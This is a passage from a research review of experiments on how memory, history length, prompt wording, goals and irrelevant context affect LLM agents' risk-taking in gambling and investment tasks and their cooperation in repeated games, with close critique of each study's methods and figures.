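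*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of memory in the Iowa gambling task, using small open models. The first agent saw a list of past results. The second kept a growing transcript that included its own reasoning. The third saw the history and also wrote short notes on strategy, which it updated as it played. All three improved over the first 40 rounds, and the agent that wrote notes finished with the highest score. This agrees with the 2024 result on summaries and reasoning. But the note-writing agent also had an extra step to think, which could explain its lead. The experiment had no stateless agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much memory helped.

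### Memories and images from unrelated tasks

In the experiments so far, the history came from the same task as the decision. An agent with persistent memory may also see material from outside that task, which can affect its choices even when irrelevant.

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) moved agents between simulations without clearing their memories. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and took part in either a simulated social network or a simulated economy before taking a test of cognitive biases. The researchers compared their answers with those of agents that had an empty memory. Memories from the social network increased agents' preference for immediate rewards and their bias towards their own group. Memories from the economy made agents value things more because they owned them, but reduced loss aversion.

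Kuroki and colleagues suggest that regularly experiencing gains and losses made agents in the simulated economy less sensitive to losses, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. It used one small model and three repeats, and it measured answers to test questions, so it can't show that such an agent would place riskier bets. Still, the content of the memories probably mattered, because a longer prompt alone would not easily explain why the two simulations affected different biases.

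In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) put irrelevant images into the context of an investment task. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 six-round games. In every round, the model chose between a bond that always paid 3 dollars and a stock that either paid 10 dollars or lost 10. A good stock paid 10 dollars 75 percent of the time, and a bad one 25 percent. The model wasn't told whether the stock was good or bad, but it was shown the stock's result after each round, whichever asset it had chosen. Each game was a new chat, and the model kept the chat history from round to round.

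If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock pays out with probability 0.25 + 0.5p and is worth 10p − 5 dollars on average. It beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. Buying the stock is justified after two payouts at the start but not after one, because the first raises p from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second raises it to 0.9.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model an image, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked what past events it brought to mind. The instructions said that the image had nothing to do with the investment. Ten people had rated how positive or negative each image was, and Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by rating. Each step up in rating raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, which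 would give 15.1 points. In the raw data, the share of stock choices rises from below 40 percent to about 52 percent.

After each round, the models estimated the probability that the stock was good. Each step up in image rating changed that estimate by only about 0.03 percentage points, and the estimates stayed close to the correct values. An image could therefore make a model take more risk without making it more optimistic about the stock. The effect on risk-taking seems to come from the text the model wrote about the image, because even for the same image, a model was more likely to buy the stock when the memories it described were more positive. The GPT-5.4 models were less affected than the older ones.

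The images don't explain all of the models' risk-taking, because the models still bought the stock more often than their own estimates justified when Zheng removed the images or told them to base the choice only on their estimate. Zheng also found no tendency to repeat the previous choice, unlike in MindGym. But the analysis compares rounds within the same short game, where a stock choice in one round leaves the other rounds with a lower share of stock choices than the game's average. This biases the result towards switching, so it is weak evidence against repetition.

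Ho and colleagues found much less influence from emotional context. They had models imagine a happy, sad, angry or anxious scene before playing the Iowa task, and kept the scene in the context. On average, the scene did not significantly change how well the models played. Anger had effects in some cases, but not always in the same direction. With a list of past results, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b explored more and settled later.

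Timing may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ho and colleagues introduced the scene once, before the game, while Zheng showed a new image before every choice. Zheng also found that images had a small effect on the models' probability estimates when the question came directly after the image. If irrelevant material matters most when it is close to the decision, a harness that places retrieved memories just before the current observation could increase the influence of irrelevant ones.

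## How agents bet after wins and losses

Gambling and investment experiments that let a model decide how much to bet can test for loss chasing directly, which the MindGym tasks can't. But most of these experiments give every agent the same kind of history and include no stateless agent for comparison. They can show whether stakes rise after a loss and how the rules and instructions affect this, but not that the record of past rounds causes the rise, since a stateless agent that knows its starting balance can also tell that it has lost money.

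### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30 percent of the time. Kelly's formula gives a best stake of zero for this bet, so an agent that knows the odds should leave before the first round.

Each game began with 100 dollars and ended when the agent stopped or ran out of money. One betting rule fixed every bet at 10 dollars, and the other let the agent bet any whole number of dollars from 5 to 100, up to its balance. The researchers tested each rule with 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional additions. The additions were a request that the agent set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule.

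| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets than when its bets were fixed. But a player who bets 10 dollars at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose 100 dollars, and the average fixed-bet game lasted fewer than ten rounds. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing bets from the effect of being able to make larger ones.

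Not knowing the odds doesn't explain most of the bankruptcies. In the four models the researchers checked, free-betting agents that were given both the payout and the win rate still went bankrupt in 7.5 to 79 percent of games. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those with both numbers led to bankruptcy about 5 to 8 percentage points less often. Only a quarter of the prompts included both numbers. With the others, an agent could reasonably have placed a few small bets to learn the odds.

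All six models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models. The newer models in MindGym were cautious in the balloon task, but they did not choose how much to bet there.

### What the agents could see

The slot machine prompt contained the starting money, the current balance and a log of earlier rounds. Lee and colleagues print an example in which the log looks like this:

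| Round | Bet | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | win | 120 |
| 2 | 15 | loss | 105 |
| 3 | 20 | loss | 85 |
| 4 | 15 | loss | 70 |
| 5 | 15 | loss | 55 |

The line "Currently 4 consecutive losses." appears below the log. An earlier version of the paper describes a log of the last five rounds and a streak line that appears after three losses in a row. The final version gives no limit on the log's length, but in a round 12 reply Claude discusses rounds 7 to 10, which fits a five-round log. These agents therefore seem to have had a short log of their recent bets and results, but not their reasoning.

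The published prompts include a line about losing streaks but none about winning streaks. An agent that changes its bets after several losses may therefore be reacting to that line as much as to the losses.

### The loss-chasing measure

Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the share of the balance staked. For every loss that leads to another betting decision, they calculate how much the share rises in the next round, relative to its previous level:

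```
rₜ = betₜ / balanceₜ
loss chasing = average over losses of max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) / rₜ)
```

If the share falls, that round counts as zero.

An agent can score above zero without changing its bet, like the slot machine player who bet 27 dollars three times in a row. A 10-dollar bet is 10 percent of 100 dollars, but after a loss it is 11.1 percent of the remaining 90, a relative rise of 11 percent. In general, if an agent bets a share r of its money, loses, and bets the same amount again, the relative rise in its share is r/(1 − r). The rise is 33 percent for a share of 25 percent, and 100 percent for a share of 50 percent, because the agent then bets everything it has left.

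In the example log, the share goes from 12.5 percent in round 2 to 19.0, 17.6 and 21.4 percent. The three changes count as 52, 0 and 21 percent, which gives a score of 25 percent, although the agent bet 15 dollars in both round 2 and round 5. Betting 15 dollars every time would have scored 17 percent. Counting falls as zero also makes random variation look like loss chasing. An agent that chose between staking 10 and 20 percent by coin toss each round would score 25 percent on average, even though it ignored its results.

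Lee and colleagues address the mechanical part by interpreting the measure as exposure to risk after a loss, which need not be deliberate, and by comparing free bets with fixed ones. After a single loss, the share rose by 10 percent with fixed bets and by 58 percent with free bets. A gap remained for streaks of up to five losses.

The comparison removes only part of the problem. After a loss, an unchanged bet is a larger share of the remaining balance, and this effect grows with the share staked. Free-betting agents staked about 19 percentage points more of their balance. If they typically staked 30 percent, repeating the same bet after a loss would raise the share by 43 percent. The 58 percent rise may therefore reflect only a modest increase in dollars bet.

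The changing balance can't explain the rise in bets after wins, because an unchanged bet becomes a smaller share of the balance after a win. With free bets, the share still rose by 28 percent on average, again with falls counted as zero, though random variation may account for some of that rise. The evidence that these agents bet more after winning, as the house-money effect predicts, is therefore at least as good as the evidence that they chase losses.

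### Bankruptcy at the same maximum bet

Lee and colleagues ran games with the same maximum bet under both rules, to separate the effect of choosing the bet size from the effect of having access to larger bets. Fixed-bet agents bet the maximum every round, and free-betting agents could bet any amount up to it. Three models played 50 games in each condition, with all five additions in the prompt. The table gives bankruptcy rates with fixed bets, then with free bets.

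| Maximum bet | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 12% | 8% → 16% |
| $30 | 0% → 20% | 2% → 40% | 12% → 66% |
| $50 | 4% → 26% | 30% → 56% | 66% → 84% |
| $70 | 0% → 40% | 2% → 56% | 20% → 62% |

Free bets led to more bankruptcies than fixed bets in all 12 comparisons, even though the agents staked less per round. At the 70-dollar maximum, Gemini placed at least one bet in every game under both rules. It staked an average of 64.50 dollars per round over 2.9 rounds with fixed bets and 47.90 dollars per round over 5.9 rounds with free bets, so its total stake was larger with free bets. But the rate of bankruptcy within the first 200 dollars of bets was still higher with free bets, at 34 percent compared with 18 percent for fixed bets.

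A further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B added one freedom at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

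Neither letting the model choose its bet once nor raising the maximum bet made much difference. The jump from 5 to 85 percent came when the model could change its bet every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is dangerous because it lets an agent choose a new bet after a loss, which is when loss chasing occurs.

Being free to change the bet also lets an agent keep playing for less money. After losing a fixed bet of 70 dollars, an agent has 30 left and must stake all of it to bet again, with a 70 percent chance of immediate ruin. An agent with free bets can continue for as little as 5 dollars. LLaMA's results in the main experiment suggest that a small stake was enough to keep it playing, even when it couldn't change the stake. With fixed bets of 10 dollars, it bet again after 94 percent of first losses, compared with 95 percent with free bets.

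Small bets alone rarely bankrupted LLaMA. In the later test, its bankruptcy rate never exceeded 15 percent at any of the four fixed stakes. In the main experiment, the share of its balance that LLaMA bet tended to rise as a game went on. The correlation between the round number and this share averaged 0.44 when LLaMA chose the size of its bets and 0.11 when the size was fixed. LLaMA therefore most likely goes bankrupt through a long series of moderate bets that take up more and more of a shrinking balance. That can happen whether it is trying to win back its losses or just doesn't reduce its bets enough.

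### Goals that move

In Lee and colleagues' investment game, the agent chooses each round between leaving safely and three gambles that lose money on average. The version for the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, offers a 50 percent chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25 percent chance of 3.6 times, or a 10 percent chance of 9 times. All three gambles have the same expected loss, so an agent that prefers the last one is choosing higher variance. The researchers again compared fixed bet amounts with amounts the agent chose, with maximums from 10 to 70 dollars. Some prompts asked the agent to set a goal, some told it to maximise its reward, and others did both or neither.

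As described, the prompts included the current balance, the permitted amount and the options, but no log of results. When an agent had to set a goal, its next prompt also included the goal from the previous round. The goal was a small persistent memory that the agent wrote itself, so agents with goals differed from the rest in memory as well as in instructions. One GPT-4o-mini reply, at a balance of 70 dollars, mentions "the need to recover from the previous loss". The model may have inferred the loss from its balance and goal, or its prompt may have included something missing from the description.

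Having a goal nearly doubled the agents' bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent across the six models. Telling the agent to maximise its reward had no clear effect. With a goal, agents also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38–42 percent of choices compared with 26–32 percent without one. Some of this extra risk could make sense for an agent with a target to reach, but the agents also raised their targets during play. They did so in 25 to 37 percent of games, counting only explicitly stated goals, and an agent that keeps raising its target never reaches its planned stopping point.

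The effect of goals on bankruptcy came almost entirely from the four closed models, where they raised the rate by 24.5 percentage points. In the two open models, goals added 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Letting models choose how much to bet also mattered less than in the slot machine game. It mostly made games longer and did not sharply raise bankruptcy. The missing log might explain this, but the two games differ in too many other ways to tell.

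### Settled and unsettled losses

Imas's realization effect predicts less risk-taking after a settled loss and more after a loss that is still open. Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested this on 25 models in *Representation Without Control*, using short casino stories. Each prompt described an earlier gain or loss, either settled or still open, and asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs in the next session and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The models never played through the gains and losses themselves. Like a one-step replay, such a story can vary the past result without changing anything the agent did.

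Of the 54,450 responses, 53,547 contained a usable bet. The models bet more after larger settled losses, contrary to the human pattern. They also bet more after large paper losses, but less after small paper losses and paper gains. They responded to the described results, but not as the theory predicts.

The comparisons give only limited evidence about the realization effect, which is a difference between settled and paper losses of the same size. Walsh and Barkett compared settled results with a small settled loss, and paper results with breaking even on paper. Their analysis can show that models bet more after a big settled loss than after a small one, but not that they bet more than after no loss. Models may also give larger numbers when the story contains larger numbers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because paper gains reduced bets.

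The researchers then examined the internal activations of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and derived a direction that separated settled from paper results in 91 percent of new pairs of prompts. Pushing the activations either way along this direction raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero. If the model used the distinction to decide how much to bet, opposite pushes should have changed its bets in opposite ways. The activations therefore contained information about whether a loss was settled, but this information did not appear to control the bet.

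Lee and colleagues had more success with a direction based on bet size, which they computed as the difference between Gemma-2-9B's activations in high-bet and low-bet rounds after removing the variation explained by balance and round number. Deleting this direction cut the average stake from 6.6 to 2.8 percent of the balance. Adding it raised stakes more after a loss than after a win. A separate direction tracked the balance, and deleting that one made Gemma bet more. Some of its caution therefore depended on its current balance rather than on memory.

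### Putting more money into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on this for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who gave 10 million dollars to one of two company divisions. It then saw how that division had performed over five years and divided another 20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the original choice. In the human experiment, people were most likely to escalate when they had made a bad choice themselves.

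The model gave the chosen division much less money after bad results than after good ones. After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen the division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. A division's past results are evidence about its prospects, so an agent that learns from results would move money away from a poor performer.

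o4-mini's answers were harder to explain when it advised another executive. After bad results, it supported none of 500 plans to reinvest in the same division, but only 12.6 percent of plans to switch. After good results, it supported 5.6 percent of plans to stay with the successful division and 85.8 percent of plans to leave it. These answers don't match how the model divided money in its own decisions, and they are weak evidence that it reasons well about costs and benefits.

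Agents did escalate when two of them discussed the decision after bad results from an earlier investment. Pairs escalated in 46.2 percent of 249 runs when one agent was in charge and the other assisted it, and in 99.2 percent of 251 runs when they were equal partners. Both kinds of pair exchanged three rounds of messages, so the difference came from their roles, not the length of the discussion. The amounts they allocated are uncertain, because the average allocations the paper gives for the two kinds of pair repeat the escalation rates and don't fit the overall average of 48.7 percent.

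In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive had stock options tied to the division, a job at risk, a divorce under way and a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model put 69 percent of a $50 million budget into the division. The experiment had no version without these details, so it can't show which of them mattered. The stock options alone could give the executive a reason to favour the division, regardless of any earlier investment.

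### Three personas at a slot machine

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 one of three personas and let it play a slot machine for up to 50 rounds per session. Each persona played 50 sessions on each of three machines. The model chose its own bets, and a win returned twice the stake.

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
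|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth, avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its situation | 37.4 |

Dubedy relates the differences to prospect theory, in which people who see themselves as losing become more willing to gamble. But the persona, balance and goal all changed together, and the goals included instructions for the rich persona to avoid risk and for the poor one to take it. An agent that just followed those instructions would produce the same order.

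Past results had little visible influence on the poor persona. It bet 6.74 dollars on average, and its bets were about the same after winning and losing streaks. It also rated the risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings barely changed over the session (their correlation with the round number was 0.03). The middle-income persona bet about 30 dollars after two or more wins and 25 after losses, which is weak evidence of a house-money effect.

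This stability is more notable on one machine, whose chance of winning began at 40 percent and rose by 5 points with each consecutive loss, up to 80 percent. After three losses, a bet had a 55 percent chance of winning, so raising the stake would have been correct. The model showed little sign of having learned this pattern. It rated the machine's fairness at 55 out of 100, nearly the same as the 54 it gave a machine with a constant 35 percent chance. But Dubedy doesn't say how much history each prompt contained, so the model may have had too few past results to learn from.

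### Results, wording or another chance to choose

Memory cannot explain some of these choices, whether reckless or cautious, because the agent made them before it had any results to respond to. In the main slot machine experiment, about two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies when it could choose its bet size (320 of 769) happened on the first bet. GPT-4.1's rich persona made 166 decisions over 150 sessions, and only 16 were bets, so it left at least 134 sessions without playing.

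Prompt wording had large effects even when the game stayed the same. In four of the models Lee and colleagues tested, the bankruptcy rate when the models chose their own bets rose from 11.5 percent with none of the five prompt additions to 59.0 percent with all of them. In the games with matched maximums, neither GPT model went bankrupt when the prompt had no additions, although both could see their losses and choose a new bet each round. Free choice of bets and visible losses are therefore not enough to bankrupt every model.

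Instructions can also reduce bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues told agents that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice. When agents could choose their bet size, up to 70 dollars, this lowered the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 percent in Gemini, from 15 to 0 percent in Gemma and from 82 to 47 percent in LLaMA. Much of the apparent compulsion to gamble thus disappears when the prompt states the conclusion that the agent should have reached from the odds.

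Copying a pattern of play from the prompt explains less. The researchers added an example game in which another player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. In six comparisons across the closed models, only Gemini with free bets clearly changed. Its bankruptcy rate was 21 percent after the cautious example and 52 percent after the escalating one. Both examples overstated the balance after a win, which made escalation look more profitable than it was. Because the examples showed another player's bets, this test doesn't rule out that agents repeat their own earlier bets.

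The agents' stated reasons are not a reliable guide to their motives. Lee and colleagues searched the replies for phrases about recovering losses and found more of them with free bets in five of the six models. But the search counts any reply that contains the word "recover", including one from GPT-4.1-mini that warns against raising the bet after three losses and another that justifies a bet of only 5 dollars.

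The evidence is strongest for the combined effect of prompt wording and repeated choice. The prompt affects how willing an agent is to keep playing, and letting the agent choose its bets allows it to continue until the money runs out. The effect of wins and losses is less certain. Stakes rose as a share of the balance after losses, but this is partly because losses shrink the balance. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its bets when given a poor persona, and o4-mini moved money away from its own failed investment. A direct test would give agents the same balance, rules and instructions, but show only half of them the log of past rounds. Removing just the line that counts consecutive losses would show whether agents respond to the losses or to the reminder.

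## Repeated games with short and long histories

Unlike a slot machine, another player might respond to how an agent played the last round. When two agents with memory play each other repeatedly, each agent's choices become part of the other's context, so one bad round can change how both play. The most detailed experiment on history length uses games of this kind.

### Why cooperation needs memory

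In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, used these payoffs for each player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 200 | 0 |
| Player defects | 300 | 100 |

Defecting earns 100 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If neither player remembers anything, a choice made now can't affect later rounds, and a self-interested player should always defect. With one round of memory, the players can follow a simple rule, which is to cooperate if both cooperated last time and otherwise defect. Suppose each round has a 99 percent chance of leading to another. If both follow the rule, each can expect 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000 points. A player that defects instead gets 300 points once and 100 per round after that,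 for an expected total of 10,200.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for players that see only a limited number of past rounds. Mutual defection also remains stable, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects. In this game, remembering one round is enough to make cooperation possible, but memory does not guarantee it.

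### From no history to 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. In the trust game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and one of them can earn 20 by defecting while the other cooperates.

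Each game matched copies of the same model for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that another round would follow with 99 percent probability, and asked them to maximise their long-run total and to reason briefly before choosing. Depending on the run, agents saw the actions and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran every combination of model, game and history length three times. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative in eight of the 28 pairings of model and game.

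| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
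| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 35.2 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust | 5.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 98.3 |

Two rounds of history raised cooperation in all 28 pairings, but longer histories lowered it in 18, an effect Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. In 15 of those 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. The other three all involved Mistral-7B. The fall could start at short history lengths. With five rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated only 36.2 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so a six-round window like MindGym's may be long enough to reduce cooperation.

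Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the agents keep seeing both until the window moves past them. A defection drops out of a two-round window after two rounds, but with an 80-round window the agents have time to add many more defections before the first one drops out. As in the hot stove effect, an agent that keeps defecting also never finds out whether its partner would respond well to cooperation.

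This explanation fits the large differences between runs. With 40 rounds of history, Gemma's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma averaged 63.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 42.4 points across runs. At least one run must have had very little cooperation while others had a lot. Three runs are too few to estimate such averages well.

In the traveler's dilemma, the cooperation rate also overstates the damage, because only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. With 80 rounds of history instead of 2, Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 88.9 to 8.0 percent, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points. Its agents mostly settled on claims of 4 and earned well above the 2 points each that they would have earned by making the lowest claim.

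### The ten pairings that stayed cooperative

In the other ten pairings of model and game, agents kept cooperating when histories were long. Five of the seven models, all but GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral, did so in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama-3.3 also did so in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, Qwen in the public goods and trust games, and Llama-4-Scout in the traveler's dilemma. Cooperation in these pairings was at least 95 percent with histories of two or more rounds, except that Qwen's rate in the trust game dipped to 90.2 percent before recovering. Liu and colleagues' description of these pairings as at least 95 percent cooperative at every history length is therefore not strictly accurate.

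No model stayed cooperative in every game. For example, Llama-3.3's cooperation rate fell from 50.8 to 6.9 percent in the trust game, although it cooperated almost perfectly in the other three. The effect of history length therefore depends on the combination of model and game.

These results show that a long history does not necessarily harm cooperation, but they are weak evidence that the agents could keep cooperating if the history contained many defections. In most of the ten pairings, cooperation was close to 100 percent with histories of two rounds or more, so an 80-round history contained few or no defections.

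Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to forward-looking reasoning. They counted forward-looking terms in the agents' reasoning, such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and terms about risk or past patterns, such as "betray" and "consistently". With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50.4 percent of the terms counted in the ten cooperative pairings and 34.0 percent in the other 18. But the forward-looking list also includes phrases about maintaining cooperation, which agents would use more when already cooperating, so the language could be a result of cooperation rather than its cause.

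### Replacing the records

To separate the effect of a history's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues replaced the older rounds in an 80-round trust game history with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares cooperation rates for histories of two real rounds, 80 real rounds, and 78 invented rounds followed by two real ones.

| Model | 2 real | 80 real | 78 invented + 2 real |
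|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

All five models cooperated more when they saw the invented records than when they saw 80 real rounds, so a long prompt alone can't explain the decline. They also cooperated more than agents that saw only two real rounds. If the invented records had only removed old defections, cooperation should have been similar with the invented records and with two real rounds, so the invented cooperation must have had an effect of its own.

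Part of that effect may be reasonable trust, since a partner that has cooperated 78 times looks reliable. But the same records show the agent cooperating 78 times, and a model may just continue that pattern. Because the researchers changed both players' past actions together, they can't separate trust from repetition. A test could keep the partner's defections and change only the agent's past choices.

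Invented records that included defections raised cooperation less in some models. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues compared purely cooperative records with records that mixed rounds of high claims by both players with rounds of low claims by both. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 percent of the time after the cooperative records and 3.1 percent after the mixed ones. Mistral fell from 52.4 to 28.8 percent, and Gemma from 99.0 to 94.5 percent. Even with the mixed records, Gemma and Mistral cooperated more than they had with 80 real rounds (35.3 and 16.6 percent), while GPT-OSS-20B stayed close to its 80-round rate of 2.7 percent.

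The two Llama models stayed at or near 100 percent in both versions. However, the mixture was meant to match the original proportions of high and low claims. If those were each model's own proportions, the Llama agents saw almost no low claims, so their result doesn't show that they can withstand a bad history.

### Agents with different history lengths

Liu and colleagues also paired a trust game agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. Both agents went through the same rounds, but the one with the longer history cooperated less in all five models. With Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rate was 32.3 percent for the short history and 4.2 percent for the long one. The partner's behavior alone therefore can't explain why an agent with a long history defects.

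The agents' roles might explain part of the gap, though, because the trust game gives its two players different payoffs and the agent with the short history was always player 1. The public goods game avoids this problem by giving all players the same payoffs. When one agent with a short history played two with long histories, the agent with the short history contributed far more than the other two if the model was GPT-OSS-20B (37.7 compared with 5.0 percent) or Mistral (70.6 compared with 48.8 percent). The gap was about five percentage points with Gemma and close to zero with the two Llama models.

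Agents with long histories did not always reduce cooperation in the group. Three Llama-4-Scout agents with short histories contributed 82.6 percent of the time, while mixed groups contributed about 89 or 90 percent of the time. Results also varied between tests of the same arrangement. Three GPT-OSS-20B agents with 80 rounds of history averaged 5.2 percent in the main experiment but 21.2 percent in the comparison with mixed groups.

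### Removing the written reasoning

Another version of the prompt told agents to give only their action. With 80 rounds of history, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 pairings, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. The largest change was in Llama-3.3's trust game, where cooperation rose from 6.9 to 100 percent. Written reasoning therefore contributes to many of the declines, perhaps because it lets the agent list past defections and justify another.

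It isn't the only cause, because the GPT-OSS models still cooperated much less as their histories grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 96.8 percent with two rounds of history to 25.3 percent with 80. Both GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before they answer, so they may have kept reasoning where the researchers couldn't see it.

Without reasoning, some agents seem to have given a fixed answer that depended little on the history, so higher cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that agents became more forgiving. Gemma never contributed in the public goods game at eight of the nine history lengths, but contributed 79.2 percent of the time with three rounds of history. Several other models also have unusual results at three rounds that resemble their results with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

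The increase in cooperation from no history to a short one also depends on whether the models reason before answering. In the prisoner's dilemma with no history, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time when they answered directly, so they did not need memory to cooperate. When they reasoned first, the same five cooperated between 2.7 and 81.7 percent of the time.

### Training a model to look ahead

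Liu and colleagues then trained a small set of weights added to Mistral-7B, leaving the original weights unchanged, on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game, from 85.3 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the traveler's dilemma. At some other history lengths in the traveler's dilemma, between 12 and 25 percent of runs still fell to low claims.

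Long histories therefore don't always prevent this model from cooperating. The improvement carried over to games with different rules and action names, so the model did more than memorise an answer. But it may have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, yet 98 percent of examples with such reasoning ended in cooperation. The tests also paired the trained model with copies of itself, and an agent that always cooperates does very well with such partners, even though it does very badly against one that always defects.

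### Other models and shorter games

An agent can be unforgiving even with a short history. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play short games with one another, with simple programmed strategies and with people. In the ten-round games of the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. When the researchers told it that the partner could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating from the third round.

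Refusing to cooperate again isn't necessarily a mistake in such a short game. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. The same argument then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. It doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' games, because each round has a 99 percent chance of being followed by another.

More cooperation isn't always better. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older models play 100 rounds against a program that always defected. Llama 2 kept defecting when it saw the last ten rounds, which was the right response. With the full history, it drifted back to full cooperation and was exploited. History length made no such difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. For Llama 2, then, a longer history increased cooperation, the opposite of the memory curse, but led to worse choices.

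Tewolde and colleagues varied history length with stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The models averaged 1.10 points in a single game. When they played the same partner repeatedly, they averaged 1.85 points with two past rounds visible, 1.77 with three and 1.85 with four. These small differences don't suggest that history length had an effect, but four rounds is far fewer than 80. These studies don't test whether the best current models would cooperate less with a long history.

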